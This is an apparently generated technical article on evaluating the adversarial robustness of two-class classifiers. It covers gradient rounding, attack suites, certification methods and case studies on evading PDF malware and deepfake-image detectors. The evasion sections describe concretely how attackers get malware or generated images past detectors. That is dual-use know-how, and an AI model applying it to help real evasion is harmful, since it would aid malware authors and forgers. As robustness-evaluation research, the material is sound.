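The 32-bit rounding that turns the cross-entropy into zero above a margin of about 17 also gives a value of exactly 1 for

$$p_y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

For a model with one score, code commonly computes the gradient of cross-entropy as

$$(p_{\text{spam}} - \text{label})\,\nabla s,$$

where the label is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. For a spam email with a score of 20, this is $1 - 1 = 0$, and the attack can't move. For a legitimate email with a score of −20, it is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, which a computer can store without difficulty. A sign step needs only the sign, so the attack on the legitimate email works normally. Confident spam can therefore look far more robust than equally confident legitimate mail purely because of how the code numbers the classes.

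With two logits, the gradient has a part for each:

$$\nabla L_y = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla z_y + p_t\,\nabla z_t$$

The factors $1 - p_y$ and $p_t$ are equal in exact arithmetic, but at a margin of 20, $1 - p_y$ rounds to zero while $p_t$ does not. The attack then raises the rival class's logit without accounting for the effect on the true class's logit.

If only the rival logit's part of the gradient is left, the attack can step in the wrong direction. Suppose a model has two features and a margin of 20, and the gradient of the true logit is $(3, 2)$ and that of the rival is $(1, 1)$. The gradient of the margin is then $(2, 1)$, so a sign step of 0.1 should lower both features and reduce the margin to 19.7. With only the rival's part, the step raises both features and the margin grows to 20.3.

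The choice of wrapper for a one-score model matters for the same reason. If the logits are $0$ and $s$, the rival logit for a spam email is constant, so rounding leaves a gradient of zero. If they are $-s/2$ and $s/2$, the rival logit rises by as much as the true one falls, so the part of the gradient left after rounding still points in the right direction.

Rounding starts to distort the balance before the margin reaches 17. At a margin of 15, computing $p_y$ with the formula above makes the factor on the true logit about 17% too large.

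At much higher margins, the rival's part disappears as well. Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, give the points at which $e^{-m}$ becomes too small to store. The other column below follows from the number of binary digits in each format:

| Number format | Margin at which $p_y$ rounds to 1 | Margin at which $p_t$ becomes 0 |
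|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 7.6 | 16.64 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 103.28 |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | 744.44 |

Yu and Xu treat the second threshold as the point where the gradient vanishes. They write the gradient in terms of differences from the highest logit, which keeps its direction correct until $p_t$ is zero. Code that handles the two logits separately can get the direction wrong much earlier. A model that runs in 16-bit arithmetic to save memory can have this problem even at modest confidence.

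### How much rounding can hide

The clearest case is a ten-class CIFAR-10 model with an unusual defence. Yu and Xu plotted the gaps between its two highest logits and found values in the thousands, while the gaps for another robust model stayed below 10. Without an attack, the model classifies 81.30% of the test images correctly. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only to 79.67%, but the four attacks in AutoAttack together lowered it to 40.22%.

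The scale of the logits caused the problem. PGD worked much better on this model once Croce and Hein divided the logits, trying factors of 10, 100 and 1,000.

Yu and Xu also attacked this model with 100 steps of PGD, using several losses. Robust accuracy was 79.12% with cross-entropy and 40.07% with the raw margin. The margin avoids the problem because its gradient, $\nabla z_y - \nabla z_t$, contains no probabilities that could be rounded.

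Their own loss did about as well, at 40.06%. It applies cross-entropy to the logits after dividing them by the current gap between the top two, and it treats that gap as a constant when computing the gradient. Across the models they tested, it was stronger than cross-entropy, the raw margin and the ratio. They attribute part of its advantage over the margin to its use of every logit, but this explanation doesn't apply with two classes, where the margin already uses both logits.

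On two classes, their loss also stays constant until the label flips, because the division gives every correctly classified input the same margin. Its gradient still points in the right direction, so PGD with a preset step size can use it. But Auto-PGD measures progress by comparing loss values. These would not change apart from rounding noise, so Auto-PGD would keep halving its step size and returning to its starting point.

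Yu and Xu also argue that small rounding errors near the decision boundary can make attacks fail. In their two-class calculation, the relative error of the gradient grows as the margin approaches zero. However, this error is only in a single number that multiplies the whole gradient, so it changes the gradient's length but not its direction and would not affect sign steps. Their evidence of failing attacks comes from models with more classes, where dividing the logits also changes how much weight each rival class gets. With two classes, the proven risk of failure is at high margins.

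If an attack finds more misclassifications on a few inputs in 64-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit, rounding was affecting the 32-bit result. The more precise arithmetic is slow, though, and only partly fixes the problem. Yu and Xu found that it moved the point at which attacks fail but barely changed the robust accuracy measured by ordinary PGD. AutoAttack checks for zero gradients at the start of an Auto-PGD run but not at later steps, so the problem can occur without a warning.

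### A working set of attacks for two classes

The raw margin is the best default loss. AutoAttack doesn't offer it for Auto-PGD, so the evaluator has to add it. Alternatively, the evaluator can leave the attack code unchanged, divide the logits by a constant that keeps every margin below about 10, and then use cross-entropy.

Ten runs of Auto-PGD and nine of FAB, at 100 steps each, use the same 1,900 steps as AutoAttack's default. Each run of an attack needs a different starting point. Torchattacks resets its random number generator to the same default seed at every call, so calling the attack twice repeats the search. Requesting two restarts within one call avoids this.

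FAB adds diversity as a minimum-norm attack, and so can a few runs of PGD with a long fixed step.

Square Attack differs most from the other attacks, and Croce and Hein's results show why it is worth keeping. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model, both versions of Auto-PGD left robust accuracy at 90.57% and FAB left it at 93.69%, while Square Attack lowered it to 88.56%. On one CIFAR-10 defence, FAB found no errors, the better Auto-PGD run left robust accuracy at 32.34%, and Square Attack left it at 20.44%. All four attacks together lowered it to 18.50%, so the gradient-based attacks found some errors that Square Attack's random search missed. These models have ten classes, but the random search does not depend on the number of classes.

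The table lists the faults with a quick test for each. Wherever the remedy involves a choice of loss, it is the raw margin.

| Symptom | Cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index error partway through | Ratio loss or nine targets | Count the output columns | Raw margin; one target or none |
| Loss stuck at −1 | Second logit used in place of the third | Print the loss at several steps | Raw margin |
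| Accuracy equals one class's share of the data; no attack succeeds | Single score read as a list of classes | Count the output columns | Logits $-s/2$ and $s/2$ |
| Confidence never above 73% | Probabilities passed as logits | Check whether each pair adds up to 1 | Remove the final softmax or sigmoid |
| Labels differ from the deployed system's | Threshold other than 50% | Compare labels near the threshold | Subtract $\tau$ from the score |
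| Many zero gradients, or one class far more robust than the other | Rounding at high margins | Divide the logits by 10 or 100 and rerun | Raw margin |
| Repeated runs give identical results | Same random seed | Compare the starting points | New seed for each run |

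## Judging whether a two-class robustness result holds

A successful attack proves a weakness, but when an attack fails, a better search might still have found an error. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy, as *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) points out.

Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines certified robust accuracy as the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at the chosen budget. In the earlier example of 1,000 emails, the attack left 570 correctly classified. If a certification method covers 410 of these, the true robust accuracy is between 41% and 57%, because the robustness of the other 160 is unknown. Stronger attacks can narrow this range from above, and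 better certification methods from below.

Certificates prove that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the filter delivers a spam email and that answer is certified, no small edit will get the email blocked. Certified accuracy therefore counts only inputs that are both certified and correctly classified.

### Checks on a failed attack

Many evaluations report only the upper bound, so a reader has to judge how hard the attack searched. Three checks help.

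**Error should reach 100% as the budget grows.** If the budget covers the whole valid range, an attacker can replace any input with one from the other class. A competent attack should therefore always succeed, unless the model gives every input the same label. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports this check for an image classifier. The classifier's accuracy under attack was 44.83% at a budget of 8/255, then 26.59%, 14.66% and 8.12% as the budget doubled each time, and 0% once the budget covered the full pixel range. By contrast, *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) found that an attack with no limit on its budget failed to reduce the accuracy of Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence, to 0%.

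This check can be more precise with two classes. At an l-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The model gives that image one label, which is wrong for one of the classes. True robust accuracy at this budget therefore can't exceed the larger class's share of the data, which is 50% if the classes are balanced. If an evaluation on balanced classes reports 70%, its attack missed some of the model's errors.

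**More steps and restarts should not change the result much.** *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that robust accuracy levelled off between 500 and 1,000 steps, which suggests that 500 were enough for that attack. But an attack whose gradients are all zero doesn't search at all, so it also gives the same result at any number of steps and passes this check, although the budget check would detect the problem.

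A one-step attack that beats a multi-step one is also a warning sign. A tie is no cause for concern on a linear two-class model with an l-infinity budget, because the first step is already the best possible.

**Gradient-free attacks should not beat gradient attacks.** An attacker can use gradients to choose which way to change the input, so an attack without them should do worse. If it does better, the gradients are probably misleading. Square Attack beat Auto-PGD by about 12 percentage points on one of the CIFAR-10 defences in the previous section. The results in *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* follow the expected order, with accuracy of 70.13% on images altered to fool a different network and 44.83% under a direct gradient attack.

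The same paper reports trying 100,000 random points around each image that had survived the gradient attack, without finding an error. This is weak evidence of robustness, because random changes move a score far less than coordinated ones. An error found by random search would still show that the gradient attack is poor.

An evaluation that fails a check is unreliable, but passing only removes one reason for doubt. Croce and Hein observed that even attempts to follow published guidelines could produce poor evaluations. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. For 13 models, it was more than 10 percentage points lower.

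### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

A defence masks gradients when it makes them less useful to an attacker without removing the model's errors. According to *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021), this can be intentional or accidental. Some defences include an operation that has no useful gradient, or are numerically unstable. Others add randomness at test time, so the gradient changes between queries.

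Defensive distillation is a well-documented failure. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, recount that its supporters claimed it cut attack success to 0.5%, and that the Carlini–Wagner attack then succeeded 100% of the time. The defence divides the logits by a constant, the temperature, during training but not afterwards. Suppose a two-class model learns a margin of 4 after division by 20. In use, its margin is 80, which is large enough for rounding to stop an attack on cross-entropy. The Carlini–Wagner attack still works because it uses the logits directly. It has no fixed budget, however, so its 100% success rate has to be read alongside the size of the changes it made.

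An adaptive attack is one the evaluator designs for a particular defence. For example, a spam filter might round every feature to the nearest 0.1 before scoring an email. A tiny change to a feature usually makes no difference after rounding, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An adaptive attacker computes the gradient as if there were no rounding, takes a step, and tests the result on the real filter. Apart from the small effect of rounding, the attacker can cause errors as easily as if the filter didn't round.

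Carlini and colleagues consider attacks designed for the specific defence the most important part of evaluating it. They argue that standard attacks with default settings are not enough, even if they are the best available, because their designers tuned them on earlier defences. The evaluator should ask what could defeat this defence and then try it. The attack must still respect the stated threat model. For example, an error at an l2 distance of 2 doesn't refute a claim of robustness to l2 changes up to 1.5.

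### Why 50% is not a floor

Accuracy under attack can fall below the 50% that random guessing gets on balanced two-class data. Random guesses are unrelated to the true label, but an attacker knows the label and pushes each input toward the wrong side of the decision boundary. If every input is within the attack budget of the boundary, accuracy falls to 0%. The logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s was wrong on 99% of images after a single attack step.

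Under the usual rules, even a filter that tosses a coin each time it classifies an email can score below 50%. If the evaluator attacks each email ten times and counts it as robust only when all ten attempts fail, about 0.1% of emails will pass.

If robust accuracy levels off near 50% as the attack budget grows, the evaluator should check each class separately, because one may be at 0% and the other at 100%. This happens when the model gives every input the same answer, and it can also happen when rounding blocks the attack in only one direction.

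### Reporting each class

A model that always gives the same answer is perfectly stable but useless, as Khan and colleagues note of constant functions in general. If the classes are unbalanced, it can also have very high robust accuracy.

Take a test set of 900 legitimate emails and 100 spam emails, and an attack that may alter both kinds:

| True class | Delivered, no attack | Blocked, no attack | Delivered, under attack | Blocked, under attack |
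|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate (900) | 880 | 20 | 850 | 50 |
| Spam (100) | 10 | 90 | 60 | 40 |

The filter's accuracy is 97% without an attack and 89% under attack. A filter that delivers everything is 90% accurate in both cases, so its robust accuracy is higher than the working filter's, and all its answers are certifiably robust at any perturbation budget.

The figures for each class show the difference. The working filter's robust accuracy is 94% on legitimate mail and 40% on spam, while the constant filter's is 100% and 0%. Averaging the two classes equally gives 67% for the working filter and 50% for the constant one. The attack's success rate on the working filter is 8% overall but 56% on the spam it had blocked.

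Sometimes only one direction of error matters, as Carlini and colleagues note about malware detection. If spammers alter only their own mail, the filter in the table delivers 880 legitimate and 60 spam emails. Spam then makes up 6.4% of the inbox, up from 1.1%.

The smaller class also has the larger sampling error. With 100 spam emails, a measured robust accuracy of 40% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points. This uncertainty is in addition to any errors the attack missed.

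### Exact verification

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no change within the budget alters the model's answer on a given input. Brau and colleagues call it complete if it also produces a counterexample whenever the answer can change. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown".

For a correctly classified input to a two-class model, the whole problem is one question about the margin:

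$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} m(x+\delta) > 0\,?$$

With $K$ classes, the true class's margin over every rival must stay positive, so a verifier has up to $K-1$ margins to check (9 for CIFAR-10 and 999 for ImageNet). It can stop once it finds a rival that can outscore the true class, but to prove robustness it must rule out every rival.

Most exact methods handle ReLU networks, in which each hidden unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Once it is settled which units are on and which are off, the margin is a linear function, and finding its minimum is easy. Consider a network with two hidden units:

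$$m(x) = 2 - \max(0,\, x_1+x_2) - \max(0,\, x_1-x_2)$$

At the input $(0.5, 0)$ the margin is 1. With an l-infinity budget of 0.4, $x_1$ ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 and $x_2$ from −0.4 to 0.4. An exact verifier can go through the four cases:

| First unit | Second unit | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0.2 |
| On | Off | 1.2 |
| Off | On | 1.2 |
| Off | Off | Impossible in this range |

The margin never falls below 0.2, so the input has a certificate.

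An incomplete verifier can save time by bounding each unit separately. Neither unit can output more than 1.3, so the margin is at least $2 - 2.6 = -0.6$. This bound is correct, but because it is negative, it doesn't settle whether the margin can fall below zero. The bound is loose because the first unit reaches 1.3 only when $x_2$ is 0.4, and the second only when $x_2$ is −0.4.

Two ReLU units give four on/off cases, but 128 units can give up to $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. Having one margin to check instead of 999 therefore doesn't make a large two-class network easy to verify. Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Katz and colleagues that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Practical tools start with quick bounds and split a unit into its on and off cases only where those bounds are too loose.

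The annual VNN-COMP competition compares such tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN, which combines quick bounds with splitting on a graphics processor, won in 2026.

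One of the benchmarks, safeNLP, has two classes. It uses two small networks with 128 hidden units each, which classify sentences from 30 numerical features. One network deals with questions about whether a chatbot is a robot, and the other with medical queries. For each sentence in the positive class, the benchmark's designers generated rewordings with the same meaning and drew the smallest box around their features. The verifier has 20 seconds to prove that the network classifies every point in the box as positive. A proof doesn't cover rewordings outside the box. The benchmark doesn't check the negative class, so a network that always answered "positive" would pass every test.

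Larger networks still strain the best tools. Ladner and colleagues include results for α,β-CROWN on image classifiers whose training was meant to make verification easier. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, 2,994 of 60,000 attempts ran out of time. Two of the CIFAR-10 models, both tested with an l-infinity budget of 2/255, show why this matters:

| Model | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible robust accuracy |
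|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |

The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, assuming that the tool settled every other image. CNN-7 has the higher certified accuracy, but the ranges overlap, so these results don't show which model is more robust.

A certificate also depends on the verifier being free of bugs. VNN-COMP deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a right one. Some of its benchmarks contain counterexamples made hard to find, to expose tools that claim false proofs. Rounding is another risk, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic and the deployed model doesn't use it. An evaluator can test for both problems by attacking certified inputs. If any attack succeeds within the budget, either the certificate is wrong or the verifier and the attack code represent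 the model differently.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify networks that are too large for exact verification. It turns the original classifier into a new one that classifies many copies of the input, each with random Gaussian noise added, and returns the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large margin, a small change to the input can't change the result.

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise in each feature, $p_A$ the probability of the winning class under noise and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues derived the standard l2 radius, which *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes as the strongest known:

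$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With two classes, the runner-up's probability is exactly $1-p_A$, and $\Phi^{-1}(1-p_A) = -\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Writing $p$ for $p_A$, the radius becomes

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$. With more classes, the other 10% may be spread over several of them. If the runner-up has only 4%, the radius rises to 0.76.

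If an input is at distance $d$ from a linear model's flat boundary, Gaussian noise leaves it on the same side with probability $p = \Phi(d/\sigma)$. Solving for $d$ gives the two-class formula, $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The proof shows that for any other classifier with the same $p$, an attacker has to move the input at least this far to overturn the vote, so a flat boundary is the worst case.

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate $p$ from a sample and use a lower bound that almost certainly holds. This limits the certified radius even if every vote agrees. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a 0.1% chance that the bound is wrong, 100 unanimous votes certify a radius of 0.75, and 100,000 certify 1.91. A stronger guarantee therefore takes more passes through the network.

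The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, so it does not cover a network deployed without the noise and the vote. The size of the guarantee also depends on the norm. An l2 radius of 0.64 on a 784-pixel image guarantees robustness only up to an l-infinity budget of $0.64/28$, or about 0.023.

### Lipschitz certificates

A function's Lipschitz constant is a limit on how fast its output can change as its input moves. If a two-class model's single score $f$ has a constant of at most $L$ in l2, moving the input by a distance $r$ changes the score by at most $Lr$. The answer is therefore safe within a radius of

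$$R = \frac{|f(x)|}{L},$$

which Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use as their starting point. They treat $N$ classes as $N-1$ two-class problems and take the smallest radius. For a linear model, $L$ is $\|w\|_2$ and the certificate equals the exact distance to the boundary.

An evaluator has to know whether the Lipschitz constant $L$ is for the single score or the pair of logits. If it is for the pair, the difference between the logits can change at a rate of up to $\sqrt{2}L$, so the certified radius is $m/(\sqrt{2}L)$, where $m$ is the margin. For $m = 2$ and $L = 1$, that radius is about 1.41. The single-score formula, $m/L$, would give 2, and an attack might flip some inputs certified at that radius.

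On a curved boundary, the certified distance is usually smaller than the true distance. The earlier example, $f(x) = x_1^2 - x_2 + 0.75$, has no single Lipschitz constant because it gets steeper without limit. But within 0.67 of the input $(1.5, 0)$, its gradient is never longer than 4.46. The score starts at 3 and can fall by at most $0.67 \times 4.46 = 2.99$ in that region, so the input is safe up to a distance of 0.67. One cycle of FAB found a misclassified point at a distance of 1.49. The true distance is 1.41, much closer to the attack's figure than to the certificate's.

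For an ordinary neural network, multiplying the constants of its layers gives a valid but usually very loose limit. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024, so a margin of 10 certifies a radius of less than 0.01. Researchers therefore design networks in which every layer has a constant of at most 1, and train them to have large margins. Brau and colleagues stress that such a network yields a certificate after a single forward pass, without a verifier or sampling.

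Hu and colleagues scaled this design up to 2 billion parameters. Their largest models for each task gave these results, with extra synthetic training images for CIFAR-10:

| Data | l2 budget | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

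The ImageNet results come from a separate model trained for each budget. None of these models has two classes, and the figures cannot be compared directly with the VNN-COMP results because their budgets are measured in l2 and VNN-COMP's in l-infinity.

The method suits convolutional networks better than transformers, the architecture behind most modern language models. Standard attention layers, which are central to transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to certify a text filter.

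Training a model to have a low Lipschitz constant does not prove that it has one. Khan and colleagues penalise their network when random noise around the training images changes its internal features too much. Their best model kept about 52.9% accuracy on MNIST under PGD with a budget of 0.20, while nearly all the models without the penalty collapsed. But the penalty covers only the points sampled during training, so they describe the robustness as empirical, not certified. Like any accuracy measured under attack, the 52.9% is an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy.

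## Attacks on real two-class detectors

A detector of malware or AI-generated images gives one of two answers, so an attacker who wants an error does not have to choose a target class. The two errors can still differ in who wants them, how much harm they do, and how far the inputs lie from the decision boundary. In practice, an altered file also has to keep working, and limiting the norm of the change does not ensure this.

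### Malware in PDF files

PDF files can contain scripts and whole programs, which makes them convenient carriers for malware. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, describe a 2013 attack on PDF malware detectors. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits this attack as the first to evade them by optimisation, where earlier attempts had used hand-made rules. The attack's gradient method also came before the discovery of adversarial examples for deep networks.

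The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords, which name types of embedded objects, occurred in a file. Biggio and colleagues collected 500 malicious and 500 legitimate files, trained the detectors on half of them and tested on the rest. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 0.5% of legitimate files, then measured how many malicious files it missed. The attacker knew the trained model completely, altered only malicious files and could add up to 50 keywords.

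A linear support vector machine missed almost all the malicious files after 5 to 10 additions. A version with a curved boundary took more additions to evade. A small neural network seemed much more robust because its score was nearly flat around most malicious files, which stopped the attack after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a term to the attack that pulled each file towards known legitimate ones, the network missed far more malware.

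The flatness arose partly because the attack followed the gradient of the network's sigmoid output instead of its logit. The hidden units were also sigmoids, so following the logit's gradient might not have removed all of the flatness.

*PDF-Malware* (2021) reports an attack that didn't need gradients. Infected files in its data usually contained little besides the malicious code, so the attacker added objects until an infected file had about as many as a normal one. More than 98% of the altered files got past a neural network. The network had apparently been identifying malicious files by their small size and simple structure, which an attacker can easily change.

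These experiments used small research models, so their success rates don't apply to commercial scanners. They do show that people value missed malware and false alarms differently. Malware authors want their files to pass, and few people gain from a false alarm. But users won't tolerate a scanner that keeps blocking their documents, which is why the threshold allowed so few false alarms. Biggio and colleagues suggest a defence that accepts only files close to known legitimate ones, but expect it to block more legitimate files.

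### Changes that no working file can have

A gradient step changes a list of numbers, but the attacker needs a working file. Some lists, such as one with 2.4 copies of a keyword, don't correspond to any file. Others describe a damaged file or one that no longer carries out the attack. Deleting an object from a PDF usually causes one of these problems, while adding an object is easy, so Biggio and colleagues let the attacker raise keyword counts but never lower them.

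Features can also depend on each other. Adding a page to a document may raise several counts at once, so the attacker can't change one of them alone. Similarly, an Android app that reads text messages has to request permission to do so, and a detector may treat that request as suspicious. Removing the request would lower the app's score, but the app would stop working.

For a linear detector, these limits change the distance formula. Let $f(x)$ be positive for malware. If the attacker can only add, only features with negative weights help, because more of them makes a file look more legitimate. In l1, the smallest change is then

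$$r = \frac{f(x)}{\max_j(-w_j)},$$

rounded up to a whole number of additions, as long as no count reaches its cap. In the earlier example with weights $(3, 4)$ and a score of 5, the l1 distance was 1.25. Both weights are positive, so an attacker who can only add has no attack at all. With weights of $(3, -4)$, two additions of the second feature are enough.

An evaluation without these limits can count errors that no attacker could cause, in which case accuracy under attack is no longer an upper bound on accuracy against real malware. A small norm budget can instead exclude feasible attacks, because an attacker may be able to add thousands of harmless objects with almost no effort.

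Keyword counts are easy to turn back into a file. Features such as counts of short overlapping character sequences are harder, because editing one character changes several counts. Biggio and colleagues suggest altering the real file at each step and choosing the edit that brings its features closest to the desired ones. Li and colleagues point out that even a working file may not serve its purpose, since an altered spam email can pass a filter but lose too much of its message to be useful.

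### Passing off generated images as real

*Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (Carlini and Farid, 2020) tested a neural network that separates photographs from generated images. Before the attacks, the detector had an AUROC of 0.97. AUROC is the probability that a random generated image gets a higher "generated" score than a random real one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every real image ranks above every generated one.

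The first attack minimized the l2 size of the change to each of 10,000 generated images, with the detector's threshold set to flag 5% of real images. A change of 0.02 was enough for half of the generated images to pass as real, and a change of 0.1 was enough for 99.9% of them. An ordinary image classifier with the same architecture needed a change more than 16 times as large for its accuracy to fall to chance.

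But the changes were too small to survive in an image file. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. An l2 change of 0.02, spread evenly, moves each value by about 0.00005, while a standard file stores values in steps of about 0.004, so saving the image rounds the change away. Carlini and Farid therefore let each value change by at most one step and minimised the share of pixels that changed. Changing 1% of the pixels made half of the generated images pass as real, changing 4% made 89.7% pass, and changing less than 11% made nearly all of them pass.

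They also ran the attack in reverse and were surprised to find it harder. Getting half of the real images classified as generated required changing just under 7% of the pixels. By this measure, the attack is easier for a forger who wants a generated portrait to pass as a photograph than for someone who wants a detector to call an embarrassing but genuine photograph fake.

The size of the gap depends on the threshold. Raising the threshold to flag fewer real photographs moves the boundary closer to generated images and further from real ones. Carlini and Farid consider their 5% false-alarm rate high, given how rare generated images are. A site that allowed fewer false alarms would make the forger's job even easier.

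Other attacks changed the image in ways that a pixel budget doesn't describe well:

| What the attacker changes | Access to the detector | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel, by one step | Full | 0.97 | 0.0005 |
| One visible patch covering 1% of the image, the same on all images | Full | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| One style setting in the image generator, the same for all images | Full | 0.99 | 0.17 |
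| Pixels by up to one step, computed on a different detector | None | 0.96 | 0.22 |

The style setting produces a new image instead of changing an existing one, so no limit on pixel changes would rule it out. The results look just as realistic.

Carlini and Farid also attacked a detector that identifies which generator made an image. They counted an attack as successful only if the detector classified the image as real, because a forger gains nothing if the detector attributes the image to the wrong generator. With more than two labels, they therefore had to state the target explicitly.

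### Newer detectors of generated images

Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, tested seven detectors, including the one Carlini and Farid had attacked, on images from four newer generators. The published version of that detector had an AUROC of only 0.46 on the new images before any attack, so a forger using a newer generator would have had little need for an attack. Retraining raised its AUROC to 0.99. Eddoubi and colleagues also retrained three other detectors, after which the AUROCs of the seven ranged from 0.73 to 0.99.

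Eddoubi and colleagues attacked 1,000 real and 4,000 generated images using PGD with full access to the detectors and an l-infinity budget of 16/255. AUROC fell to 0.00 for five detectors and to 0.03 and 0.05 for the other two. The changes survived when the images were saved as files, but Eddoubi and colleagues don't claim that the changes are invisible at this budget.

An AUROC of 0.00 is less impressive than it sounds when the attacker alters both classes. Suppose real images score −4, generated images score 4, and an attack can move any score by 5. Altering both classes moves the real images to 1 and the generated ones to −1, so AUROC drops from 1 to 0. If the attacker alters only the generated images, they move to −1 while the real ones stay at −4. Every generated image then passes as real at a threshold of 0, but AUROC is still 1.

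The figures are therefore not comparable with Carlini and Farid's, which came from attacks on generated images alone. The figures also don't show which error was easier to cause. Eddoubi and colleagues chose AUROC because it needs no threshold, and they had no threshold calibrated for their data. Their "attack success rate" is the percentage drop in AUROC, not the share of images that change label.

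Even with full access, the attack missed some errors. It used only ten steps, because longer runs on one model tend to transfer less well to others. On one detector, it left AUROC at 0.05 with a budget of 16/255 and at 0.07 with 32/255, although a larger budget can't raise the worst-case AUROC. At 32/255, changes computed on the other six detectors lowered this detector's AUROC to 0.01. This stronger result, obtained without access to the detector, suggests that the full-access search was weak.

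### Airplanes and frogs

In *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) used a two-class task to compare two ways of building a model. They took 12,000 small images of airplanes and frogs, converted them to greyscale and kept 2,000 for testing. Each model compresses an image's 1,024 pixels into 100 to 200 numbers, then passes these to a small neural network.

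Both models compress images with principal component analysis (PCA), which computes weighted sums of pixels that capture as much of the variation between images as possible. Each sum can use every pixel in ordinary PCA, but sparse PCA sets most of the weights to zero. Steunou and colleagues expected this to leave an attacker fewer pixels to exploit.

Their theory covers models whose last stage is linear. Let $W$ be the compression matrix and $u$ the weights of the last stage. The combined weights on the pixels are $W^{\top}u$, and the l-infinity distance to the boundary is the margin divided by their l1 norm, as for any linear model. Suppose the combined weights have an l2 norm of 1. Their l1 norm is 32 if they are spread equally over all 1,024 pixels, but only 8 if they are spread equally over 64, so at the same margin an l-infinity attacker needs four times the budget in the second case,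 while the l2 distance stays the same.

The experiments fit this pattern, although the certificates don't cover the networks tested, which aren't linear. Steunou and colleagues ran three white-box attacks, including PGD with 40 steps, at budgets from 0.01 to 0.20. Accuracy on airplanes and frogs fell more slowly with sparse PCA, while accuracy without an attack was nearly the same. The advantage was largest for l-infinity attacks. They plot these results as curves and give percentages only for a parallel ten-class test on handwritten digits. In that test, a single sign step of 0.1 left the ordinary model below 80% accuracy and the sparse one above 95%.

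The l2 test was much milder than the l-infinity test, although both used the same numerical budgets. The largest l-infinity budget allows all 1,024 pixels to change by 0.20, which gives an l2 length of 6.4, or 32 times the largest l2 budget. The sparse model's advantage shrank under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. Square Attack may simply have been weaker, but sparsity might also be making some errors harder to find with gradients instead of removing them.

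An attacker has nothing to gain from having an airplane classified as a frog, and neither error is worse than the other. Reporting one accuracy figure for both classes is therefore less of a problem than it would be for malware, but it still doesn't show whether airplanes or frogs lie closer to the boundary.

### Benign and malignant tumours

In breast cancer diagnosis, the two errors have very different consequences. Calling a malignant tumour benign can delay treatment, while calling a benign one malignant leads to further tests. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, compared five robust methods on 569 cases, 357 benign and 212 malignant. The models used the texture, area and smoothness of cell nuclei, measured from images.

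Before training, Zhang and colleagues replaced each measurement with its rank, scaled from 0 to 1. They let attacks change these ranks by up to 0.08 in l2 norm and trained every method for attacks of that size. Changing one feature by 0.08 moves a case past 8% of the training cases, or about 36 patients. That might be a tiny difference in the measurement where values are crowded, but a large one where they are sparse. The attack can also produce combinations of ranks that no real cell would have.

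They split the data at random 100 times and averaged the test error over 17 budgets from 0 to 0.08:

| Method | Average error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| ALPHA, their own method | 6.35% | 0.17 points |
| PGD adversarial training | 6.79% | 0.18 points |
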